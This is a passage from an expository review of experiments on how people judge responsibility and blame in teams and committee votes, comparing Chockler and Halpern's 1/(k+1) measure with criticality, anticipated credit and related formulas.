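and the degree of responsibility is 1/(k* + 1). If the person is already pivotal, k* is 0. If there is only one path, k* is just its length and the measure agrees with 1/(k+1). Extra paths make k* smaller, in the same way that extra resistors connected in parallel lower the total resistance of a circuit.

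Alice has three paths of length 1, one for each partner. So k* = 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3, and her degree of responsibility is 1/(1/3 + 1) = 3/4. Each partner has a single path of length 1, so their degree of responsibility stays at 1/2.

In the first team, when everyone fails, C and D each have two paths of length 2, so k* = 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 and their degree is 1/2. A and B have one path each and stay at 1/3. When only C succeeds, D is pivotal if either A or B succeeds, which gives D two paths of length 1 and a degree of 2/3, while A and B have 1/2. People's ratings differed in the same direction. But A never has more than one path in this team, so the multiple-paths measure makes the same predictions for A as the structural model and fits A's ratings no better.

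Zultan and colleagues say that the paths and changes could stand for mental steps, or for how hard it is to imagine the alternative situation. They don't assume that people carry out this calculation in their heads.

The formula has a serious defect as a general measure of responsibility. Under majority rule, it makes each supporter in a unanimous vote more responsible as the number of voters grows. In a 3–0 vote, a supporter is pivotal if either of the other two switches, which gives two paths of length 1 and a degree of responsibility of 2/3. In a 5–0 vote, two of the other four must switch. There are six ways to choose them, so the degree is 3/4. In an 11–0 vote, five of the other ten must switch. There are 252 ways to choose them, so the degree is 252/257, or about 0.98. The degree rises because the number of paths grows much faster than their length. As a result, a supporter in an 11–0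 vote is almost as responsible as one in a 6–5 vote, even though Chockler and Halpern introduced degrees of responsibility to distinguish these two cases.

### A second team

Zultan and colleagues devised the multiple-paths measure to account for ratings they had already collected, so they needed new ones to test it. In Experiment 3, they recruited 40 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These participants judged a team that wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or A and B both do. The result is therefore

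min(max(min(A, B), C), D).

(The equation printed in the paper does not match this rule, which the paper states correctly in words.)

Unlike in the first team, B is now A's complement, because A's success helps the team only if B also succeeds. C is now A's substitute, because C can do alone what A and B do together. As before, the participants judged cases in which everyone failed, only B succeeded, or only C succeeded.

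The team can't succeed unless D does. If everyone fails, D becomes pivotal if C succeeds (a path of length 1) or if A and B both succeed (a path of length 2). So k* = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and D's degree of responsibility is 1/(2/3 + 1) = 3/5. The structural model uses only the shorter path and gives D 1/2. C becomes pivotal if D succeeds, which takes one change, so C has 1/2 under both models. A becomes pivotal if B and D both succeed, which takes two changes, so A has 1/3 under both.

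The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 0 to 20.

| Who succeeded | Player | Structural model | Multiple paths | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.00 |
| Nobody | B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.35 |
| Nobody | C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15.35 |
| Nobody | D | 1/2 | 3/5 | 19.25 |
| Only B | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 12.08 |
| Only B | C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11.87 |
| Only B | D | 1/2 | 2/3 | 19.08 |
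| Only C | A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 8.13 |
| Only C | D | 1 | 1 | over 19 |

The results supported the main new prediction. People blamed D significantly more than C when everyone failed and when only B succeeded, although the structural model gives C and D equal degrees of responsibility in both cases. When everyone failed, people also blamed C more than A or B, as both models predict.

The effect of substitutes and complements also survived the change of roles. A got more blame when B succeeded than when C did, which is the opposite of what happened in the first team. This makes it unlikely that the earlier results were due to something peculiar about the players' labels or positions in the diagram. (The 1/4 for A when C succeeds again needs the 2004 definition. If B and D had succeeded and C had been left alone, the team would have won despite A's failure, so under the 2005 revision A's degree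 is 0.)

But three of the results do not fit either model. First, A's blame did not rise when a complement succeeded. Both models predict an increase from 1/3 to 1/2 when B succeeds, but the average went from 13.00 to 12.08, which is not a significant change. This prediction has now failed in all three experiments. Moving from two changes to one may still affect blame, but any effect must be quite small.

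Second, C's blame fell from 15.35 to 11.87 when B succeeded. Zultan and colleagues call this surprising, since none of the models they considered predicts a fall. Under both the structural model and the multiple-paths measure, C needs only D's success to become pivotal, whether or not B succeeds. They note that B and C are substitutes, so the fall at least fits the general idea that a substitute's success reduces blame. It also makes some sense given what the team still lacked. When everyone failed, only C could have supplied the missing part alongside D without further help. Once B had succeeded, A could have supplied it just as well. People then blamed A and C almost equally, as both models predict, but they did so by lowering C's blame instead of raising A's.

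Third, D's average rating was above 19 out of 20 in all three cases, while D's predicted degree of responsibility rose from 3/5 to 2/3 to 1 under the multiple-paths measure. Zultan and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have had no room left to rise. That is probably true, but people still gave nearly the maximum blame to a player whose predicted degree was only 3/5. When everyone failed, D was no more pivotal than C, and both models assigned D well under full responsibility. D differed from the others in criticality, because the team could not have won without D whatever the others did. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, find that criticality is closely linked to how people think about responsibility.

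## Why are equally decisive teammates rated differently?

Criticality matters most in a case where the formula 1/(k+1) ranks people in the wrong order. Suppose every member of two four-person teams fails. On the team with a disjunctive task, each member was pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. On the team with a conjunctive task, each member was three changes away from being pivotal and has a degree of 1/4. Yet Lagnado and colleagues found that people hold a member of the conjunctive team more responsible. They found the same for teams of two, where the formula gives 1/2 for the conjunctive team and 1 for the disjunctive team.

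The other measures don't explain the difference either. In the conjunctive team, a member has only one path to being pivotal, and its length is 3, so the multiple-paths measure also gives 1/4. (One passage in the paper swaps the two teams when discussing this measure, but the plotted ratings clearly show which team got more blame.) Equal sharing gives 1/4 in both teams, since four people failed in each.

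The ratings make more sense if we consider each member's role before anyone played. In the conjunctive team, nobody could make up for a member's failure, whereas in the disjunctive team any of the other three could, much as any of several bystanders could help a victim. Lagnado and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine judgments of how close a person came to being pivotal and how critical the person was beforehand.

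### Three formulas for criticality

The paper considers three ways to calculate criticality. The simplest to state is expected pivotality, the probability that a person's contribution will turn out to be pivotal. It comes from Rapoport's 1987 work on games in which a group gets a benefit only if enough members pay towards it. If a group of n people needs T contributions, and each of the others contributes with probability p, a member's criticality is

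C(n − 1, T − 1) · pᵀ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵀ,

where C(n − 1, T − 1) is the number of ways to choose T − 1 contributors from the other n − 1 people. With six people, a threshold of four and p = 0.6, this is 10 × 0.216 × 0.16, or about 0.35.

A member of a disjunctive team is pivotal only if everyone else fails, while a member of a conjunctive team is pivotal only if everyone else succeeds. If each player is as likely to succeed as to fail, these events are equally probable for teams of the same size. Expected pivotality is therefore 1/2 in two-member teams and 1/8 in four-member teams of either kind, so it can't explain why people treat the two kinds differently.

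The sharing heuristic gives a criticality of 1 to anyone whose success the team needs. If several players can do the same job, it divides the criticality of that job equally among them. A member of a conjunctive team gets 1 whatever the team's size, while a member of a disjunctive team gets 1/2 if the team has two members and 1/4 if it has four.

The remaining formula measures how much a player's failure would reduce the team's chance of winning:

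1 − p(win given failure)/p(win given success).

In a conjunctive team, p(win given failure) is 0, so the result is 1. In a disjunctive team, p(win given success) is 1. If A fails in a disjunctive team of two, the team still wins half the time, so the result is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In a team of four, at least one of the other three succeeds with probability 7/8, so the result is 1/8.

| Formula | Two players, one success enough | Two players, both needed | Four players, one success enough | Four players, all needed |
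|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pivotality | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Sharing heuristic | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Reduced chance of winning | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |

The sharing heuristic needs no probabilities, but it cannot take a player's ability into account. The last formula can, and Lagnado and colleagues found that its predictions for their teams were almost identical to the heuristic's.

### Varying criticality and pivotality separately

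The researchers recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge contestants playing the dot-clicking game in an imaginary game show. Participants first rated how critical player A was in eight teams: the four in the table and four mixed teams, such as one that needed C, D and at least one of A and B. The heuristic's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.62 for expected pivotality.

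Participants then saw nine sets of four results and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible A was for each one. Some sets kept criticality the same and varied k, while others did the reverse.

In one set of four results, the team could not win without A and lost each time. When A was two changes away from being pivotal, the average rating was 48.00. It was 57.55 when A was one change away, and 82.05 and 90.03 in the two cases where A was pivotal. A's criticality was the same throughout, so criticality alone can't explain the differences in ratings.

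In another set, everyone failed in four mixed teams:

| What the team needed | Criticality (heuristic) | 1/(k+1) | A's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and at least one of A and B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31.43 |
| A, B and at least one of C and D | 1 | 1/3 | 54.18 |
| D and at least one of A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/2 | 25.13 |
| A and at least one of B, C and D | 1 | 1/2 | 66.35 |

The first two rows have the same k, and so do the last two, but in each pair A got far more blame where the team could not succeed without A. This is good evidence against 1/(k+1) as a complete account, but not for criticality in particular, because the multiple-paths measure also predicts more blame in the second row than in the first (1/2 against 1/3) and more in the fourth than in the third (3/4 against 1/2). The evidence against multiple paths comes from the teams in which everyone failed at a purely disjunctive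 or conjunctive task, where that measure gets the order wrong too.

Criticality doesn't account for every difference between equally decisive players. Suppose a team needs A and at least one of B, C and D. If A fails and at least one of the others succeeds, A is pivotal. A's average blame was 84.05 when only one of the others succeeded and 95.08 when all three did. Lagnado and colleagues suggest that people also consider how many changes it would take to stop A from being pivotal, which is one more failure in the first case and three in the second. Equal sharing of blame could also explain the difference, since A was one of three players who failed in the first case and the only one in the second.

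It can't explain a similar difference in credit when everyone succeeded. A's credit rating was 83.78 in the team that needed A and any one of the others, but 72.30 in the team that needed A, B and one of C and D. Perhaps people count changes away from being pivotal, as the researchers propose, or perhaps they give A extra credit for being the only indispensable player.

### How much the overall fit shows

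To combine the two factors, Lagnado and colleagues used a weighted sum:

rating = a + w · criticality + (1 − w) · pivotality.

Here a is a constant, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and pivotality comes from either the structural model or the simple counterfactual model. The correlations with the average responsibility ratings were:

| Measure of pivotality | Alone | With expected pivotality | With the sharing heuristic |
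|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Simple counterfactual | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Structural, 1/(k+1) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Adding the heuristic to 1/(k+1) raises the correlation from 0.77 to 0.90 and the share of variation explained from 59% to 81%. The two factors' predictions were only weakly correlated with each other (0.29 across the 36 results), so overlap between them accounts for little of this improvement.

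The table is much weaker evidence about whether people count changes. The structural and simple counterfactual models made very similar predictions for these results, with a correlation of 0.97, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.89 gives little reason to prefer either model. However, the combination with 1/(k+1) had a smaller typical error, 10.8 points against 13.9.

Lagnado and colleagues argue that the set with constant criticality favours the structural model, because people held A responsible even when A was not pivotal, and the simple counterfactual model gives 0 in such cases. That is right about the simple model by itself, but once we add criticality, an indispensable player gets some blame whether or not they were pivotal. The number of changes is then needed only to explain the rise from 48.00 to 57.55 in that set as k falls from 2 to 1, and the paper reports no significance test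 for this rise. Lagnado and colleagues describe it as slight, which fits the earlier experiments, where going from two changes to one had no detectable effect on A's blame. The earlier finding that a substitute's success reduces the blame of a player who wasn't pivotal anyway is better evidence that people consider more than whether someone was pivotal.

### Criticality as anticipated credit

If people do use criticality, they may understand it as anticipated credit, as Gerstenberg and colleagues propose. Anticipated credit is the probability that a player will be pivotal given that the team wins. It equals the share of the team's possible wins, weighted by likelihood, in which the team would have lost if the player had failed.

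If each player has an even chance of success, a disjunctive team of two can win in three equally likely ways, and A is pivotal only in the one where B fails, so A's anticipated credit is 1/3. A disjunctive team of four can win in 15 ways, and A is again pivotal in only one, which gives 1/15. A conjunctive team of any size can win in only one way, and everyone is pivotal in it, so each player gets 1.

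Anticipated blame applies the same calculation to losses, and the results are reversed. A gets 1 in a disjunctive team, because the team loses only if everyone fails. In conjunctive teams, A gets 1/3 with two members and 1/15 with four. Averaging anticipated credit and blame, weighted by the chances of winning and losing, gives expected pivotality again. The differences in credit and blame cancel out in this average, so expected pivotality doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of team.

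Anticipated credit is closely related to the formula based on a reduced chance of winning, which Gerstenberg and colleagues call the necessity model. When players succeed or fail independently, one can show that

anticipated credit = necessity × p(the player succeeded, given that the team won).

For A in a disjunctive team of two, this is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The extra factor makes a player's own ability matter. Necessity depends only on the rule and the other players, because it compares what happens if the player succeeds with what happens if the player fails, and ignores how likely the player is to do either.

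Necessity, anticipated credit and the sharing heuristic fit the criticality ratings from 2013 equally well, so Gerstenberg and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between them.

In the first, 40 people judged teams of three in a quiz show, rating how critical A and B were on a scale from 0 to 20. Under the important rule, the team wins if A answers correctly or if B and C both do. The sharing heuristic divides the criticality equally between A and the pair, then gives each member of the pair the pair's full share, so A and B both get 1/2. But the team has five ways to win, four with A answering correctly and one without (the paper counts six in total). A is pivotal in three of them and B in only one, so their anticipated credit is 3/5 and 1/5. Necessity is also higher for A, at 3/4 against 1/3 for B.

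On average, people rated A as more critical than B (17.18 versus 12.00). This counts against the heuristic, but averages can make people look more systematic than they are, and only 24 of the 40 participants rated A higher. The averages closely matched both necessity and anticipated credit, but a baseline that predicted the same rating for every player was the best fit for 17 participants, more than any of the formulas was.

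The second experiment varied the players' ability. Seventy first-year students at University College London saw how often each of three players had succeeded in ten practice trials. For each of 24 teams, they estimated the chance of winning and then rated each player's criticality from 0 to 10. The teams were disjunctive, conjunctive or mixed. A mixed team needed A and at least one of B and C to succeed.

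Suppose A succeeded in seven practice trials and B in three, and C's record varies. In the mixed team, the formulas give C these values:

| C's successes in ten trials | Necessity | Anticipated credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

People's ratings of C rose with C's ability, as anticipated credit predicts. In the disjunctive and mixed teams where only C's record changed, each extra practice success raised C's criticality by about 0.43 points. In conjunctive teams, people rated everyone highly regardless of ability, which also fits, because anticipated credit is always 1 in those teams.

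| Formula | 2013 ratings | Quiz show | Varying ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing heuristic | 0.97 | 0.89 | – |
| Necessity | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Anticipated credit | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Anticipated blame | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Expected pivotality | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Anticipated credit was also the best fit for 50 of the 70 students in the last experiment, while necessity was the best fit for three. It is clearly wrong in one case, though. When all three members of a disjunctive team had succeeded in seven practice trials, it gives each member a value of 0.06, compared with 0.22 when all had succeeded in only three. The value is lower because a player with better teammates is less likely to be the only one to succeed. But people rated the players about equally critical in both cases.

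People ignore losses when they judge criticality, which is somewhat odd because the experimenters asked how critical a player was for the team's "outcome" or "result", and both words cover losing as well as winning. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may have taken the question to be about success. That reading would be natural for a game show but less so for a committee vote, where passing a policy isn't necessarily a success. People may also have imagined that the team had won and asked themselves who had probably caused the win, which would raise the ratings of skilled players in a disjunctive team and of every player in a conjunctive one.

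Another group of students saw the same teams and judged how much effort each player would make. Their answers were much like the criticality ratings, except that in conjunctive teams they expected weaker players to try harder than stronger ones. This fits expected pivotality better, because a weak player with strong teammates is most likely to decide the result. So people don't always seem to disregard losses when they think about who might matter.

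### Batteries and children

The same two factors affect judgments about machines. In *Responsibility attribution about mechanical devices by children and adults*, Gordo, Gómez-Sánchez and Moreno-Ríos (2023) asked people about a battery with four wires. It works if the green wire, the blue wire and at least one of the yellow and orange wires work. Under the sharing heuristic, the green wire therefore has a criticality of 1 and the yellow wire has a criticality of 1/2. Gordo Gordo's doctoral thesis, *Errores deductivos en escolares y adultos* (2021), gives detailed results from an earlier version of the study.

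The participants were 169 Spanish schoolchildren aged 8 to 13 and a group of university students. (The thesis puts the number of students at 47, but its statistics cover 38.) They rated how critical a wire was for making the battery work, and how responsible it was when the battery failed, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average responsibility ratings were:

| Wire | Criticality | 1/(k+1) | Younger children | Older children | Adults |
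|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, when only green fails | 1 | 1 | 7.72 | 8.41 | 9.68 |
| Green, when blue also fails | 1 | 1/2 | 6.88 | 6.52 | 6.88 |
| Yellow, when orange also fails | 1/2 | 1 | 5.84 | 5.58 | 5.53 |

Every group rated the green wire higher when it was pivotal than when it was not. The difference was 0.84 points for third and fourth graders, 1.89 for fifth and sixth graders, and 2.80 for adults.

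To show that criticality affects responsibility, Gordo Gordo compares the green wire in the first row with the yellow wire in the last. Both were pivotal, but people rated the green wire much higher. The comparison is flawed because dividing the blame equally among the broken wires would also give the green wire more. The green wire was the only one to fail, whereas the yellow wire was pivotal only because the orange wire had failed too.

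Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem, because two wires failed in each case. The formula 1/(k+1) gives the yellow wire twice as much responsibility as the green one, but all three groups gave the green wire more. The thesis doesn't test this difference statistically, but Lagnado and colleagues found the same reversal when everyone failed, in a different task and country.

In the 2013 experiment, participants always rated criticality before responsibility, which could have led them to consider criticality when they otherwise would not have. The battery study addressed this possibility by having about half of its participants rate responsibility first. The order made no significant difference to the effect of criticality on their responsibility ratings.

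The evidence on how children make these judgments is weaker. The structural model requires imagining that something had gone differently, an ability still developing at these ages. The researchers therefore gave the children a short test of such reasoning and compared the scores with how strongly each child's ratings depended on whether the green wire was pivotal. Only one of the three questions they analysed correlated with this dependence, at 0.25. It asked what really happened if someone says that Ana would not have won a competition even if she had trained hard. The correlation for the overall score was 0.10, which was not significant. Older children did better on the test and were also more sensitive to whether the wire was pivotal, so age alone might produce a weak correlation.

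In *Who Is to Blame?* (Gómez-Sánchez, Gordo and colleagues, 2023), adults judged the people and AI systems involved in a plane crash. They too rated agents as more critical when their contributions combined conjunctively, and held agents more responsible when their errors were fully pivotal. They held people more responsible than AI systems, but only when pivotality was reduced.

### Does a second factor explain the ratings?

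Adding criticality to the formula may describe the ratings without explaining them, because a model with two factors and an adjustable weight can fit many patterns, and nothing in the theory determines the weight.

The weighted sum gives a member of a failed conjunctive team more responsibility than a member of a failed disjunctive team of the same size only if w is greater than 1/2. But in the set where criticality was constant, ratings rose by about 57 points for each unit of 1/(k+1). On a scale of 0 to 100, this implies that 1 − w is about 0.57 and w about 0.43, so no single weight fits both results. Lagnado and colleagues let w differ from one set to another when they plotted their model's predictions beside the ratings, which hides the conflict.

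How the results were presented may be part of the reason. Participants saw four results at once and may have paid most attention to whatever differed between them. Only the rules and team sizes differed when everyone failed in every team, and only the players' results differed when the rule stayed the same. The battery study showed its cases one at a time, but its ratings don't fit a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1 either. The adults' ratings imply a weight of 0.83 for criticality and 0.56 for pivotality, and the children's imply 0.48 and 0.28.

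But the case for criticality doesn't depend on the weights. If k is the same for two players and people consistently blame the more critical one more, then something besides k affects their judgment. The researchers also calculated the criticality values from the rules of each game and checked them against separate ratings of criticality, rather than choosing them to fit the responsibility ratings.

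Criticality also helps explain why C and D received extra blame when everyone failed in the cooking contest, which 1/(k+1) could not explain. The team needed both C and D, so each has a criticality of 1, while A and B each have 1/2.

It is harder to explain why criticality should affect judgments made after the event. Lagnado and colleagues cite the legal theorist Peter Cane, who argues that it makes sense to hold people responsible for the past only if they failed to meet responsibilities they already had. A player whose success the team needs arguably has a greater duty to succeed. This would explain the effect, but it doesn't work for batteries. People held a green wire more responsible than the yellow one, even though wires have no duties.

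Another possibility is that participants' answers mix two meanings of "responsible". Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that the word can refer to having a task as well as to having caused a result. If the answers do mix them, 1/(k+1) could still be a reasonable measure of causal responsibility, and the experiments would be measuring something broader. The wires again make this explanation less convincing, though a wire could also be said to have a task.

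Anticipated credit makes the second factor less arbitrary, because it defines criticality in terms of being pivotal. People would then be asking a similar question about the ways the team could have won and about what actually happened. But Gerstenberg and colleagues tested this definition on ratings of criticality, not ratings of responsibility after a result. The definition also doesn't explain why people assigning blame for a loss should care who would have deserved credit for a win.

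The two factors together do not explain one earlier result. In the team that needed D to succeed, along with either C or both A and B, C's blame fell when B succeeded, although k stayed the same. C's criticality could not have changed either, because it depends on the situation before anyone played.

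## Do people's ratings of voters follow the number of changes?

In the team games, players can differ in criticality as well as in k. For example, only one chef in a cooking team may be making the dessert. This doesn't happen in a committee where every member has one vote, because they all have the same role. It is also easy to vary k in a committee vote, since each surplus vote raises it by one.

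### 170 committee votes

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 208 participants in the United States how imaginary committees of three or five politicians had voted on a policy. Participants saw which party supported the policy, each member's party and vote, the threshold and the result. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible a member was for the policy passing or failing.

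There are 5,312 ways to combine the parties, votes and thresholds. Many differ only in the order of the members, and removing these duplicates left 340. The researchers also dropped votes in which most of the committee went against their own party, which left 170. Each participant saw 17 of the 170, and about 21 people judged each vote.

Participants rated only members whose vote matched the result. In 80 of the situations these members came from both parties, and participants rated one from each, so there are 250 average ratings in all. Everyone they rated was a cause of the result under Chockler and Halpern's definition, with a degree of responsibility between 1/5 and 1. The study therefore can't show whether people agree that members who voted the other way have no responsibility.

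The second of the four experiments in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) almost certainly uses the same sample as the earlier paper. Both papers report 208 participants, 86 of them female, with an average age of 36, and both have the same 170 situations and 250 averages, although the average completion times differ slightly (6.61 and 5.96 minutes). Langenhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that part of their research had appeared in the earlier paper. The agreement between the two papers is therefore not a replication, since both analyse the same experiment.

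### Closer to pivotal, more responsible

At every threshold, people rated members as more responsible the closer those members were to being pivotal, whether the policy passed or failed. The formula therefore correctly predicts the general direction of the ratings.

However, the ratings differed much less than the formula's values. In a regression with 1/(k+1) and criticality as predictors, ratings rose by 24.11 points for each unit of 1/(k+1). This implies a rating of roughly 69 for a pivotal member, whose degree of responsibility is 1, and 50 for a member four changes away from being pivotal, whose degree is 1/5. This compression isn't a serious objection by itself, because people's slider ratings needn't match the formula's scale. A more serious problem is that the regression explained only 33% of the variation in the average ratings, almost all of it through 1/(k+1) rather than criticality.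 Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since only about 21 people rated each member.

Even the rise at each threshold has two possible explanations. At a given threshold, each surplus yes vote adds both one change and one more person who helped pass the policy. The same is true of surplus no votes when a policy fails. Ratings would therefore show the same pattern if people divided responsibility equally among everyone on the winning side. Separating the two explanations requires comparing votes with different thresholds.

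### Lone voters

Suppose a committee of five passes a policy and the member being rated is pivotal. That member cast the only yes vote if the threshold is 1 yes vote, and was one of five yes voters if it is 5. The formula gives the member a degree of 1 in both cases, but people gave the most responsibility to the only yes voter. When the policy failed, they gave the most to a pivotal member who cast the only no vote at a threshold of 5.

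The ratings suggest that Chockler and Halpern were right to be uneasy about ignoring the number of voters. Braham and van Hees's index distinguishes the lone voter from the others, but it would not explain why ratings also depend on how close someone was to being pivotal.

Criticality doesn't explain the ratings of lone yes voters. If one yes vote is enough and each member of a five-person committee is equally likely to vote either way, the formula based on a reduced chance of success gives a lone yes voter a criticality of 1/16. Each member of a committee that needs every vote has a criticality of 1, yet people rated the lone yes voter as more responsible.

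### Yes votes and party loyalty

People also rated members about nine points higher for voting for a policy that passed than for voting against one that failed, with the other predictors held constant. The formula treats the two cases alike. Langenhoff and colleagues suggest that people take a yes vote as a sign of real agreement, while a no vote could come from someone with no strong opinion. They also relate the result to earlier findings that people judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions, although voting no is also an action.

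They had not predicted this effect, and the design makes it hard to interpret. Participants rated only members on the winning side, so every yes vote they rated helped pass a policy and every no vote helped defeat one. They may therefore have held yes voters more responsible because of the yes vote itself or because the policy passed.

Party had a smaller effect. When a policy failed, people gave more responsibility to members of the party that supported it than to members of the other party. When a policy passed, there was no significant difference. Gerstenberg and colleagues had expected this pattern. A member who helps defeat their own party's policy is voting against expectations, and was also more critical beforehand because their support was more likely. When the policy passes, members of the supporting party are still more critical, but the surprising yes votes come from the other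 party, so the two factors predict opposite differences.

### Two analyses of the same ratings

The 2015 paper explains these patterns largely by what is normal. It measures normality by whether a member voted with their party and by the share of the committee (including the member) that voted the same way. The share is 1/5 for a lone voter in a committee of five and 1 in a unanimous vote. The table shows how many points a one-unit increase in each predictor added to a rating.

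| Predictor | Pivotality and criticality | Pivotality and normality | All predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(k+1) | 24.11 | 15.95 | 15.14 |
| Criticality | −1.16 | – | 6.66 |
| Voted with own party | – | −3.67 | −3.66 |
| Share voting the same way | – | −26.82 | −27.03 |
| Policy passed | – | – | 8.93 |
| Variation explained (R²) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

All the coefficients in the table are significant except the one for criticality in the first regression.

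Langenhoff and colleagues use different predictors. The first is surprise, which they calculate as the gap between a member's vote and the vote an observer would expect from the member's party and the other votes. The others are 1/(k+1) and the number of causes, meaning the number of members who voted for the result. Their models' predictions had these correlations with the 250 average ratings:

| Predictors | Correlation |
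|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.29 |
| 1/(k+1) and number of causes | 0.76 |
| Surprise, 1/(k+1) and number of causes | 0.77 |
| The same three and whether the policy passed | 0.81 |

The papers seem to disagree about expectations. In 2015, adding the two measures of normality greatly improved the fit. In 2021, adding surprise raised the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.77. (The improvement was small but reliable, since the model with surprise was clearly better at predicting ratings left out when fitting it.)

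The two papers disagree mostly about what to call the same quantity, the share of members who voted the same way as the person being rated. Participants rated only members on the winning side, so the members who voted that way were the causes of the result, and their share is the number of causes divided by the size of the committee. One paper treats this share as a sign of how unusual the vote was, while the other treats it as a fact about causation. Their estimates are also close. In a committee of five, going from a lone vote to a unanimous one lowers the rating by about 21 points in the earlier analysis and about 23 in the later one.

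The later analysis gives some reason to prefer the causal interpretation. Each additional cause lowered the responsibility rating by 5.72 points even with surprise in the model. The number of causes should have mattered little if lone voters got more responsibility only because their votes were surprising. The measure of surprise already takes account of how the other members voted, and in a separate experiment it had a correlation of 0.98 with people's own ratings of surprise.

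The fitted weights in the later analysis also imply that the number of causes, here the people on the winning side, mattered about twice as much as k over the range that the experiment covered. Suppose all five members vote yes. Each is pivotal if the threshold is 5, and four changes away from being pivotal if it is 1. The formula gives each a degree of 1 in the first case and 1/5 in the second, but the weights imply a difference of only about 11 points. A lone yes voter at a threshold of 1 has the same degree as one of the five at a threshold of 5, but the weights imply that the lone voter gets about 23 points more, assuming the votes are equally surprising.

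This ratio differs between experiments. Langenhoff and colleagues' third experiment included a vote on whether to change the font of government documents to Arial. There, ratings rose by 38.40 points for each unit of 1/(k+1) and fell by only 2.77 points for each additional cause, and the true effect of additional causes could be zero. The estimates are imprecise because the experiment used only five voting patterns, but they suggest that k can matter much more than it did in the larger study.

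### How important was the vote?

People may mean several things by "responsible", so Langenhoff and colleagues also asked a narrower question. In their first experiment, 40 people saw 27 votes by five-member committees and rated, from 0 to 100, how important one member's vote was for the result and how surprising it was.

Ratings of importance followed the formula much more closely. They correlated 0.88 with 1/(k+1) alone, 0.54 with the number of causes alone, and 0.92 with a combination of the two. The researchers had chosen the 27 votes to produce a wide range of predictions, which tends to raise correlations, so these figures are only roughly comparable with those for responsibility.

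Four of the votes show why people's ratings depended on both factors:

| Threshold | Yes votes | k | 1/(k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1/5 |

People rated the lone yes vote about 22 points more important than one of the five yes votes at a threshold of 5, though both were pivotal. The lone voter also belonged to the party that opposed the policy, so surprise may have contributed. Importance fell by about 20 points when k rose from 0 to 1, and by a further 32 points when k rose from 1 to 4, whereas the formula gives a larger drop from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 4. The number of causes helps explain this mismatch, since there were two yes votes when k was 1 and five when k was 4.

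Of the 27 votes, 24 had also appeared in the study with 208 participants. For these 24, the researchers used a regression to predict that study's average responsibility ratings from the other group's average importance and surprise ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual averages. Each extra point of importance went with 0.43 more points of responsibility, and each extra point of surprise with 0.14 more.

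Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the result can't come from individuals trying to make their own answers consistent. But it is only partly a prediction, because the researchers estimated the weights from the responsibility ratings themselves. The first group's ratings supplied only the pattern across the 24 votes.

### The shape of the curve

Langenhoff and colleagues' fourth experiment gives the clearest view of how ratings change with k. Fifty people judged 24 votes by committees of five, in which the threshold was always two and the policy always passed. The policies differed in how morally bad people found them, but the averages for each number of yes votes still form a clear pattern:

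| Yes votes | k | 1/(k+1) | Importance | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 88 | 87 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 53 | 61 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 48 | 55 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/4 | 37 | 49 |

Responsibility ratings dropped by about 27 points with the first surplus vote, then by 5 and 7 points with the next two. This pattern looks much more like 1/(k+1) than a steady decline, and across the 24 votes the correlation between the formula and the ratings was 0.96. The pattern also fits the team games, where the difference between being one change away and two changes away was too small to detect.

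Participants answered the importance and responsibility questions on the same screen, which may partly explain why the two ratings correlated at 0.99. Langenhoff and colleagues acknowledge that k and the number of causes rose together because the threshold never varied. The shape of the ratings supports the formula over a straight line, but it doesn't show that people were counting changes rather than voters.

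### Paying to punish voters

Participants in the experiments described so far had nothing at stake. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) gave people real money and let them punish those whose votes had cost them some of it.

The experiment involved 144 students in Zurich, divided into groups of three voters and three receivers. By majority vote, the voters chose between an equal split, which gave everyone 5 points, and an unequal one, which gave each voter 9 points and each receiver 1. They voted in turn, and everyone could see the votes. A randomly chosen receiver could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the voters, split among them in any way. Under the unequal split, that was all the receiver had gained from the vote. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs.

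Before learning what had happened, all 72 receivers said how they would punish the voters after each of the eight possible sequences of votes. The table gives the average punishment for seven of them, leaving out the one where everyone voted for the equal split, which drew almost no punishment. Bold type marks the voter who completed a majority for the unequal split.

| Votes in order | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
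|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50 | **1.85** | 0.86 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86 | **1.92** | 0.26 |
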